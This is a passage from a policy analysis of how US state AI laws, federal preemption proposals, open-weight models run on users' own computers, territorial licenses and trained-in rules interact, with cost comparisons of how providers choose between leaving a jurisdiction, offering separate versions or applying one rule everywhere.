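States could make another argument for requiring developers to change a model. Four Justices in the pork case gave no weight to a business's preferred way of operating. States could argue from this that they may regulate a shared model even if the developer can't tailor it, because the developer can train its one model to the strict standard, maintain a second version or block users in the state.

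Making a separate version for one state makes less financial sense for an AI developer than for a pork farmer. If California buys a tenth of a farmer's pork, the farmer can enlarge roughly a tenth of the pens. Training a model costs the same whether it serves one million people or 300 million, so a small state's version would cost as much as everyone else's. Fine-tuning an existing model would be far cheaper, but the cost would recur. Five Justices thought even the pork producers faced a substantial burden. A developer that had to retrain a model for one state could plausibly show a larger burden, and would have a reasonable chance of at least getting a court to weigh it against the law's benefits.

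The problem would be worse if two states required incompatible training. One might require developers to reduce differences between racial groups in hiring recommendations, while the other forbade them to adjust a model with race in mind. No single set of weights could satisfy both, so a developer would have to make a second version or leave one of the states. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 26-189 create no such conflict. They mostly require developers to describe their models and report problems, and a developer would struggle to convince a court that this burden is clearly excessive.

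The wording of a state's law can therefore matter more than its goal. If Colorado required employers to check that their hiring software treats applicants in the state fairly, each employer could test and adjust its own system, whereas a rule telling developers how to balance their training data would affect employers everywhere. SB 24-205 didn't clearly do either, because it required "reasonable care" and left developers to guess whether a filter or a contract would be enough or whether they had to retrain the model.

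### Where federal preemption stands

Congress could remove most of these questions by preempting state AI laws, but it has repeatedly declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House asked again for a national framework in March 2026.

The most developed attempt is a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the preemption covers state laws "related to AI development", which is close to the division that Perault and Ramaswamy want. The draft would put SB 53 and the RAISE Act at risk but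 would probably leave in place most rules about what a chatbot tells its users.

Some laws would be hard to classify. SB 26-189 regulates how businesses use AI to make decisions, but it also requires developers to describe their training data, so a court might have to decide whether part of it regulates AI development.

In exchange for preempting state laws, the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Labor unions and consumer advocates still opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That article too describes a freeze on state laws about AI development, which is narrower than its headline suggests. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of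 advanced AI.

By September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick way to pass a law. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

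Democrats then won both houses, and they take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible, along with tougher oversight. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Trump wants to displace state laws, and many Democrats want stronger duties for developers, so the obvious bargain would combine the two. The June draft was a version of that bargain, and its reception suggests Democrats would want considerably more than audits before giving up state laws.

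Even a successful bill would leave the EU's duties in place. A developer that sells its model in Europe would still have to respect a French publisher's opt-out when it trains the model that Americans use.

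## Open-weight models that run on the user's own computer

A company can give people in Nevada and Ohio different answers only while they reach the model through its software. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't use that software. Free programs such as Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio have made running models locally practical for individuals and small organizations, according to *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026). The user picks a model, the program downloads the file, and the user's processor then produces the answers.

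If the user in Reno types "You're my therapist now" into such a program, the sentence needn't leave the machine. No server looks up an IP address, so no company learns that the request came from Nevada, and no filter or state-specific instruction applies. The site that supplied the file saw an IP address once, during the download, but the laptop may have crossed several state lines since then. The user doesn't even need an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. (Local use isn't automatically private, though. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) warns that a program may still keep logs or send usage data to its maker.)

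When the law changes, developers can't force an update to a model that users have already downloaded. If Nevada tightened its rules next year, the provider of a hosted model could change a setting on the day the new law took effect. The developer of an open-weight model could only publish a revised version, and users could keep running the old one. Users can also alter the restrictions that a developer trained into a model.

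Often nobody breaks the law when a model on a user's own computer does something that local rules restrict. Nevada's ban on AI therapy applies to companies, not to a person in Reno who asks a model on a laptop to act as a therapist, and it probably doesn't cover the developer of a general-purpose model either. The user goes without the protection that the legislature intended for people in Nevada.

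### How good are the models people can run at home?

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through a company's servers. But hardly anyone can run the best open-weight models at home.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI capability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

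These figures grow by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Raschka also notes that AI labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates are mostly longer. In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

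The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) saw something similar when it revised its Intelligence Index in October so that most of the index relied on private questions or answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The firm also changed several of the tasks at the same time, so the private questions and answers may not explain the whole increase.

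The leading open-weight models are too large for home computers. In April 2026 the top three each had at least a trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis. Even compressed to four bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 GB of memory, so the parameters alone would fill about sixteen cards. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) tested models of up to 80 billion parameters on high-end consumer machines and treats memory as one of the main constraints.

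Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, does fit. It scores far below the leaders on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*.

| Model | Where it can run | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's servers and its partners' | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A data center or a very expensive workstation | 46 |
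| Qwen3.8 27B | A good gaming computer | 20 |

(The Qwen score comes from a slightly later revision of version 5, so small differences would mean little, but these are not small.)

The same model looked much stronger on the previous version of the index. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted in August that it scored 52, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. By the autumn, the firm had made the test harder, changed what it covered and put the scores on a different scale, so the lower score doesn't mean the model had become worse.

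Compression also reduces quality. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using earlier Qwen models in a small software business. He found that they paid for an expensive graphics card within two or three months, but he still wouldn't let them work unsupervised. They sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up, most often when he compressed them to fit a consumer card.

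Local models lag by a fairly predictable amount. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, for example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the index of the time, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the latest index scores suggest that it may now understate the lag on long, difficult tasks.

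How much this weakness matters depends on the law. Laws about catastrophic risks mainly concern the most capable models, which most people can't run at home. Chatbots used as companions or amateur therapists can be much less capable. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested local models on everyday chat messages and reasoning questions, and found that they could answer 88.7 percent correctly. The conversations that California and Nevada regulate are therefore among the easiest to move to a laptop. Most people won't bother, because a hosted app is free and already on their phone, but anyone willing to install a program can avoid their state's rules.

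### Licenses that leave out whole countries

Some developers, including Meta, use the license to try to keep their open-weight models out of particular places. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, the license withheld rights to the multimodal versions from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion did not apply to the small text-only versions. Meta kept the clause for Llama 4 in 2025, and it covered every model in that family because they all accept images.

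The Chinese technology company Tencent went further with models such as the video generator HunyuanVideo. HunyuanVideo's license "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea", and it forbids using even the model's output there.

Meta's license depends on where a person or company is based, while Tencent's depends on where the model is used. Under Meta's license, a Berliner on holiday in New York is still excluded, but a New Yorker visiting Berlin is not. Under Tencent's, the New Yorker could not generate videos while in Berlin. Meta also makes an exception for end users of a product that contains the model, so a German may use an American app built on Llama but may not download Llama and build the app.

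Neither company can see whether people follow its rules. The closest thing to enforcement is a check before download. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Meta's official Llama pages require people to log in, accept the license and give their name, date of birth, country and employer or other affiliation. This stops Europeans who answer truthfully and gives Meta a record of who agreed to which terms, but it doesn't track where the file goes after the download.

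People can also get Llama without filling in the form. Meta's license lets them redistribute the models as long as they pass on the terms, and Unsloth, a company that makes tools for adapting models, has posted versions on Hugging Face that anyone can download without giving their details. A European who downloads one is still unlicensed, but nothing blocks the download. Meta had also failed to restrict access to the first LLaMA. It offered the model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but by then too many people had the file for the requests to stop it spreading.

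Even lawful copies multiply quickly. *we quantized Qwen3.8-27B and compared it with community GGUFs* describes 16 compressed versions that somebody on Hugging Face made the day Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, ranging from 28.9 GB down to 8.5 GB, and compares them with 20 that other people had posted. Compression changes the file, so a website that tried to block the model by recognizing the original file would miss all of these versions. Alibaba allows them. Artificial Analysis lists the model under the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-software license that permits commercial use. The rights it grants are "perpetual" and "worldwide", and Alibaba can't withdraw them just because a country changes its laws.

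A territorial exclusion does little to keep a model out of a territory, but it can change who is responsible for it there. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 cover the case where a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but another business builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The Commission treats that business as the model's provider, with the provider's duties under the AI Act. This gives a small company in Munich a strong reason to choose a different model, but it does not affect a student there who runs the model at home.

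### Rules that travel with the weights

A developer can still influence what a downloaded model does by training it before release. That training influences the model wherever it runs, including in places where the rule that motivated the training has no legal force.

Chinese models are the best-studied example. Since August 2023, China has required chatbot services to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to test for this. A company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those in testing. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a second bank of questions that it should answer. These rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They don't require a company to train refusals into the weights, and a company could meet much of the standard with filters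 on its own servers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, appears to have done both with R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. That month the magazine *WIRED* put politically sensitive questions to R1 in DeepSeek's own app, on an American hosting service called Together AI, and on a computer in *WIRED*'s office. In the app, R1 began to answer a question about how the Chinese authorities treat journalists, but then an apology replaced the whole answer. A filter on DeepSeek's servers caused this. The other two versions didn't have the filter, but they still gave evasive answers or repeated the Chinese government's position on some subjects. *WIRED* didn't measure how often each version refused.

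Promptfoo, an American company that makes tools for testing AI, wrote 1,360 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China, and R1 refused about 85 percent of them. Promptfoo chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't measure how often R1 refuses prompts about Chinese politics in general. The company also used R1 through an intermediary rather than on its own machine, so some refusals may have come from something a host added rather than from the model's weights.

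Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave 646 politically sensitive prompts to R1 and compared the reasoning it writes before replying with its final reply. Sensitive material in the reasoning was often missing from the reply or expressed there in blander words. A server-side filter can delete an answer but is unlikely to rewrite one so smoothly, which suggests that the suppression comes from training.

The clearest evidence about the weights comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran downloaded DeepSeek models on its own servers in 2025. It reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models tested. The agency was not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, and repeating a narrative is different from refusing a question. Still, filters on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the result,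 because the test didn't use those servers.

DeepSeek has replaced these models, and newer ones may behave differently, but any version keeps its training when it runs on a user's own computer. A person in Ohio who runs R1 on a private machine avoids DeepSeek's filters but still gets the model DeepSeek trained, along with some of the effects of a Chinese rule that never applied in Ohio. The same would happen with a more popular rule. If an American developer trained a model to suggest a crisis line because California required it, users in Jakarta would get the suggestion too, perhaps with an American phone number.

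Training a rule into a model's weights therefore works poorly when the rule differs by jurisdiction. A developer could train a model to prompt users for their state and apply that state's rules, but the model would have to rely on whatever the user typed, and it would not reflect changes in the law made after its training.

### Who can a state still regulate?

Several businesses still have some control over an open-weight model after its release, but none has all the control that a hosted model's provider has.

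| Who | What a law can require | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing, documents, a gated download, or no release at all | Copies that people already have |
| Download site | Removing a model, or blocking downloads from one place | Mirrors, file-sharing networks and converted copies |
| Cloud host | Local rules for any model it runs as a service | Much of what customers do on machines they rent |
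| Deployer | Every behavioral rule that applies to its product | People who run the model without the product |
| Device maker | Removing apps from its store, or passing on a user's age | Programs that users install from elsewhere |
| User | Not using the model for illegal acts | Private use that nobody discovers |

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before releasing it and almost none afterward. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties but not from the copyright duty. The exemption doesn't apply to models powerful enough to pose systemic risks.

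A state also has to be able to enforce its rules against the developer. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, nine from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. California could sue OpenAI fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou that gives its model away and has no office in the United States.

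Download sites are easier to find, since most people use one of a few. A site can geoblock a model as Bluesky blocked Mississippi, with the same errors about location, but one person who gets the model can share copies with a whole state. China's experience suggests that blocking at the border has limits. People in mainland China have been unable to open Hugging Face directly since 2023, yet they can get many of the same models from mirror sites or from ModelScope, a Chinese equivalent run by Alibaba.

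The best open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so most people who use them do so through a company that runs them on its own servers. Even the small Qwen3.8 27B is available from ten such hosts, according to Artificial Analysis. These hosts can apply the same gates and filters as a closed provider. A law that regulates whoever runs the model will therefore cover much open-weight use without imposing anything on the developer. It won't cover customers who rent a server and install the model themselves unless the host inspects what they are doing, which those with confidential data would strongly oppose.

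Businesses that build products on open-weight models are the easiest to regulate. SB 243 already holds the maker of a companion app responsible, and a maker that runs the model itself can't blame a provider's filters, because it has full control over the instructions, the filters and the weights. That control makes these businesses better able, in some ways, to follow local rules than businesses that rent a closed model.

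Regulators have used app stores to restrict a chatbot without restricting access to its model's weights. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app the following month. People in both countries could still download DeepSeek's R1 model from Hugging Face. The regulators were concerned about personal data flowing to DeepSeek's servers, and a local copy of R1 sends DeepSeek no data, so they had little reason to restrict the weights.

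Device makers such as Apple or Microsoft could in theory design an operating system that blocks unapproved models, but a model file is just data, and anyone can rename or rebuild the open-source programs that run it. To block unapproved models reliably, the company would have to stop people from running software of their own choosing, which is a drastic way to enforce a chatbot rule. More realistically, the operating system could share information about the user with apps. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at setup and pass an age range to apps from January 2027. A local chatbot app could use that age range to protect children without sending anything to a server. Operating systems could share the user's state in the same way, since phones can already detect their location. This would work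 only if the app's maker chose to comply or a state could punish the maker for refusing.

A state can still punish users for what they do with a model. England, for example, makes it a crime to create an intimate image of another person without consent, and the offense is the same whether the software ran in a data center or on the user's own computer. The police will usually learn of it only if the user shares the result or someone reports it. Most criminal law works this way, and it may be good enough for fraud and deepfakes, which have victims who can complain. It doesn't help with rules that protect users from the chatbot itself, such as a requirement that a companion chatbot disclose that it is a machine, because a lonely fourteen-year-old isn't going to report a violation.

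### Should developers answer for every copy?

Because people can evade any control applied after a model is released, some legislators would rather regulate its developer. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from modified copies. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

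The case for such a duty is strongest where a mistake is both serious and permanent. If a hosted model turns out to help people build biological weapons, the provider can withdraw it the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can't, so any testing has to happen before release, and only the developer can hold back every copy. Harm of this kind also crosses borders. If someone in Ohio uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital's computers in Fresno, California's interest in the model doesn't depend on where the download took place. A rule that covered only copies located in California would do little to protect the hospital.

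The objection to holding an open-weight developer liable for every copy that reaches California is that California would then be deciding what people in Ohio may download. The provider of a hosted model can switch off a feature in one state, but an open-weight developer can't. It can ask people where they live before they download the model, but it can't track where the file goes afterward. Under such a rule, its only safe course is not to release the model to anyone. Geolocation has solved this kind of problem for the Californian artist in Judge Preska's *Pataki* opinion, but it doesn't help the developer.

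The developer's protection under the Commerce Clause depends on the tests described earlier, and the states have won most of the recent cases. But a legislature can avoid much of the problem through the standard of liability it chooses. If a law requires only a reasonable gate, such as Meta's form, the developer can refuse Californians and serve Ohioans, and it isn't liable when somebody passes the file along. California gets less protection, because determined people will still obtain the model. This approach is sensible for a rule about companion chatbots, where most people will use whatever is convenient, but bad for one about biological weapons, which is meant to stop the few people who would take the trouble to evade the gate.

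Perault and Ramaswamy's proposal to leave model development to Congress is therefore more persuasive for dangerous open-weight models than for almost anything else in this debate. But Congress hasn't acted. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, who favors open models, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". National rules would also share a problem with state rules, because people could still get models from outside the jurisdiction. If Congress forbade American companies to release a model, people in Ohio could still download a Chinese one, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

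## How providers choose between leaving, separate versions and one rule for all

After people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do little to respond to a new state law. The provider of a hosted model can leave the state, offer a separate version there, or apply the new rule to all its users.

People who warn about a patchwork of state laws often don't mention the option of offering separate versions. Manne, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, write that firms must either adopt California's standards nationwide or lose access to the country's largest state economy. This is close to true for cars, because a manufacturer has to design an engine for one emissions standard or another. Manne and colleagues count 17 states, plus Washington, D.C., that have adopted California's vehicle standards, and together these cover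 more than 40 percent of the US car market. The claim is much less true of a chatbot, which can show a notice to users in California and omit it for users in Nevada.

### Comparing the costs

A provider chooses the cheaper of a separate version for the jurisdiction and one rule for all, or leaves if both would cost more per year than the revenue it earns there. The cost of a separate version includes the penalties the provider expects to pay for local users whom that version misses. The cost of one rule for all includes the business the provider loses in places that don't require the rule.

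Suppose, to use invented figures, that *R* is $10 million, *S* is $2 million, and the separate version misses 5,000 users.

| Penalty per missed user | *L* | *S* + *L* | *U* | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2.5m | $4.5m | $7m | Separate version |
| $2,500 | $12.5m | $14.5m | $7m | One rule for all |
| $2,500 | $12.5m | $14.5m | $12m | Leave, and lose $10m |

When *U* is $7 million, the choice changes at a penalty of $1,000 per user, because 5,000 such penalties equal the $5 million difference between *U* and *S*. If better geolocation reduced the number of missed users to 1,000, *L* would fall back to $2.5 million at a penalty of $2,500 per user, and the separate version would again be cheapest.

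Real penalties cover at least this range. When Google settled an Illinois lawsuit over face grouping in Google Photos, people with valid claims could expect $200 to $400 each, according to Android Central's *Google Photos feature leads to a $100M settlement payout*. Mississippi can fine social networks up to $10,000 per user.

The comparison assumes that a provider's liability ends when it leaves, which was not true under Utah's VPN clause. In the last row of the table, if the law penalized the provider for the same 5,000 people getting past its block, leaving would cost $22.5 million instead of $10 million. Applying the rule everywhere would then be cheaper, at $12 million.

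The choice also depends on how many states have the same rule. Suppose ten states like the one in the last row pass identical laws. Leaving all ten would cost $100 million, and penalties for missed users would come to $125 million, but one rule for all would still cost about $12 million. A provider that would have left a single state would instead apply the rule nationwide. If the ten states passed ten different rules, *U* would rise with each one, and the result would be much harder to predict.

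### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory of why companies choose one rule for all comes from *The Brussels Effect*, in which Bradford (2012) argued that market forces make EU rules global without treaties or threats. The theory extends an older idea called the "California effect". Companies that want to sell in California must meet its strict standards, and economies of scale then give them a reason to use the same standards for everything they make (Bradford, 2014, *Exporting Standards*).

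Bradford sets five conditions, and most of them correspond to a term in the cost comparison. The jurisdiction needs a large market, so that leaving is expensive. It needs a capable regulator, since otherwise companies could ignore its rules at little cost. It must choose strict rules, because a lax rule changes nothing for a company that already obeys a stricter one. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away. Rules that protect consumers usually meet this condition because most consumers stay where they are, while a bank can move its capital out of a country that regulates it heavily.

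The fifth condition is that the company's conduct is "non-divisible", meaning the company can't split it between markets or wouldn't gain by doing so. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, says this condition does "the most analytical work" in the theory, and gives three forms of it. Legal non-divisibility applies to a global merger, which the companies can't complete in one country and abandon in another. Technical non-divisibility applies when engineers can't separate the service by market. Economic non-divisibility applies when they could, but the company would lose too much of the benefit of scale.

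A notice on a chatbot's screen is divisible in all three senses, but the model's training data is not, at least without a second training run.

Some companies also choose one rule to protect their reputation. Bradford points out that a firm may not want to tell customers elsewhere that it takes better care of Europeans. But reputation can also stop a strict rule from spreading. Bradford notes that technology companies haven't adopted China's rules on online speech worldwide, though they are stricter than Europe's. A chatbot that refused to discuss Chinese politics with anyone would comply in both Shanghai and Chicago, but it would lose so many customers in Chicago that *U* would be enormous.

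Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the EU's draft AI Act. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15 percent of the world market for AI, which is enough to keep most large companies from leaving. They also examined how early in development a company has to "fork" a product into two versions. If a rule affects the training data, the company must fork early and maintain two systems from then on. If it requires a disclaimer, the company can fork late by changing the interface. Tesla similarly used a software update to reduce Autopilot's capabilities in Europe while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

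From this, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a Brussels effect for only some parts of the Act. They thought it most likely for certain "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software that manages workers. They expected at most a weak effect from the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, because a company could easily do this for Europeans alone. They thought outright bans were unlikely to spread, since a company can withdraw the banned product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

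The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so nobody can test the main prediction. The prediction about bans seems right so far, because X blocked some of Grok's images only in places where they were illegal.

### When no rule is the strictest

Bradford (2014) writes that when the conditions hold, "the more stringent regulator prevails", which assumes that one regulator is more stringent. Siegmann and Anderljung explicitly make a related assumption in their model, that a product that complies with EU law automatically complies with every other jurisdiction's law.

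Each law permits a set of behaviors. A single policy can satisfy two laws if their sets overlap, but one law is stricter than the other only if its set lies entirely inside the other's.

| Relation | Example | One policy for both? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | California allows 15 days to report an AI safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours | Yes, New York's deadline |
| Overlapping | One state requires a crisis hotline number, and another limits children to an hour a day (invented) | Yes, but only by doing both |
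| Incompatible | One state requires a company to keep chat logs, and another requires it to delete them (invented) | No |

In the overlapping case, neither law is stricter on every point, so a company that wants one policy has to combine them. Everybody then gets a hotline number and children everywhere get a time limit, a combination that neither legislature voted for. Each additional state law can make the combined policy stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures in 2026, so the combined policy could become quite strange even if no two laws contradict each other.

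OpenAI has faced legal demands that were close to incompatible. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered it to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, even if privacy laws might require deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, but makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, so European regulators might have excused OpenAI for obeying the judge. A separate European version would not have removed the conflict, because the order applied to what OpenAI kept on its servers. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

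Two state laws on mental health could conflict for a single app. Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental state, while New York requires AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. Suppose a company sells one app to the public in New York as a companion, and to therapists in Illinois as something for clients to use between sessions. The detector has to be on in New York but may have to be off in Illinois, depending on whether a court thinks that recognizing a message about suicide counts as detecting a mental state. The company couldn't safely use one policy for both states, but it could easily offer two versions. When laws conflict like this, a provider can't solve the problem by applying the strictest rule everywhere, and can serve both states only by following each state's law locally.

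Separate versions don't help when a state law conflicts with federal law, because both apply to the same user. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". If a state required developers to adjust a hiring model's predictions and the FTC considered the adjustment deceptive, a court would have to decide whether federal law preempts the state's. Manne and colleagues, who would like more preemption, concede that preemption claims based on a conflict are hard to win, because a state only has to show that companies can comply with both laws, meaning that the two sets of permitted behaviors overlap.

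### Faces in Illinois and Texas

The clearest examples of separate versions come from biometric privacy. Illinois and Texas both restrict how companies collect and keep measurements of people's faces. Illinois lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, while only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law.

Google has withheld features from these two states more than once. In 2018 its Arts & Culture app began matching users' selfies to paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, according to ABA Journal's *Google app feature matching selfies to art is blocked in 2 states*. In 2025 Google confirmed that people there couldn't ask Google Photos to edit their pictures by describing the change they wanted. Google didn't say why. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* points out that the feature works only with face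 grouping turned on, and that Google had recently settled biometric claims in both states. The legal explanation is therefore very likely but remains an inference. (Engadget gives the Illinois settlement as $200 million, twice Android Central's figure.)

The block may also have been incomplete. PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal* (2025), citing the *Houston Chronicle*, reports that the same feature was available in other apps, in web browsers and on iPhones.

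Amazon was more open about its reasons. Its Ring doorbell cameras have a feature, Familiar Faces, that recognizes regular visitors. Amazon told reporters that it would not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, according to EFF (2025). EFF counts at least 16 other states whose privacy laws often require consent before companies collect sensitive data, but Amazon named only places that actively enforce their biometric laws. When EFF asked about the other states and Europe, Amazon replied in writing that it expects customers to use its products lawfully. Amazon seems to have responded more to expected penalties (*L*) than to the wording of the laws.

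A doorbell is also unusually easy to locate because it is attached to a house. Amazon will identify nearly all of its cameras in Illinois, so a separate version leaves it with little risk there.

Ring's local blocks did create a legal risk elsewhere. In 2026 a Virginia man, Charles Sigwalt, sued Amazon on behalf of people whose faces Ring cameras had scanned (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sued Over Ring Security Camera Facial Recognition Feature* (2026)). In his complaint, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc*, he argues that the blocks show Ring "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws" and chooses not to do so for everyone else. If judges or juries find this persuasive, a company that protects people in one state will be easier to sue in the others. Separate versions would then carry a further cost that the simple comparison leaves out.

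Facebook responded to the same Illinois law by dropping face recognition everywhere. It paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that suggested whom to tag in photos, and in November 2021 it announced it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's face data. Facebook's problem was harder than Ring's. A user in Ohio can upload a photo of a friend from Chicago, so Facebook can't tell from the user's location whose face is in the picture. If Facebook had switched the software off only for users in Illinois, it would still have scanned many Illinois residents' faces. In explaining the shutdown, Facebook cited both public concern about face recognition and uncertainty about the law.

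### Companies that leave, and companies that wait

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and at least one company left almost at once. Ash, an app that calls itself the "first AI designed for therapy", stopped people in Illinois from setting up a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). In a notice quoted by AEI, the company told them that the state was still working out its policies and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois", so the law clearly caused this exit. An Associated Press report published by Fortune (2025) found that some therapy apps had blocked states with bans, while others were changing nothing for the time being.

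A separate Illinois version of an app like Ash is hard to imagine, because the law forbids the main thing the app does. Users there would have little reason to open a version without therapy. A general chatbot that sometimes comforts people would still be useful for much else after a similar change, so its provider has less reason to leave.

As more states ban AI therapy chatbots, these apps give up more of the US market by leaving. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as well as Illinois and Nevada. Illinois has a little under 4 percent of the US population, and all seven together have 9 to 10 percent. If the bans are similar, a company can write one restricted version for all seven states, which makes a separate version more attractive.

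Companies that withheld AI products from the EU have mostly released them there later. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. Apple released Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU about five months later. Meta has withheld some Llama models for longer, but it releases those models as weights, which it can't adjust afterwards.

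A delay costs a company only part of a year's revenue, and the company may learn that the rule is milder than it feared. It is hard to tell how much of each delay the law caused. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, but the update that brought Apple Intelligence to Europe also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, which would have taken time under any law. Companies that want a rule changed also have a reason to blame it for a delay.

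In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Before returning, it gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. The same week, it gave ChatGPT users everywhere a setting to turn off chat history and keep those conversations out of training. Italy's order clearly led to the temporary exit and the European form. It may also have led OpenAI to release the worldwide setting sooner, though business customers wanted something similar for their own reasons.

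### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the usual example of a Brussels effect, but companies responded to it in all three ways. Microsoft announced that it would extend the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had contracts with its Irish subsidiary. Those contracts would have given them a claim to European protection. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European visitors, and two months later more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in the EU. American local newspapers earn almost nothing from European readers, so they gave up little by leaving.

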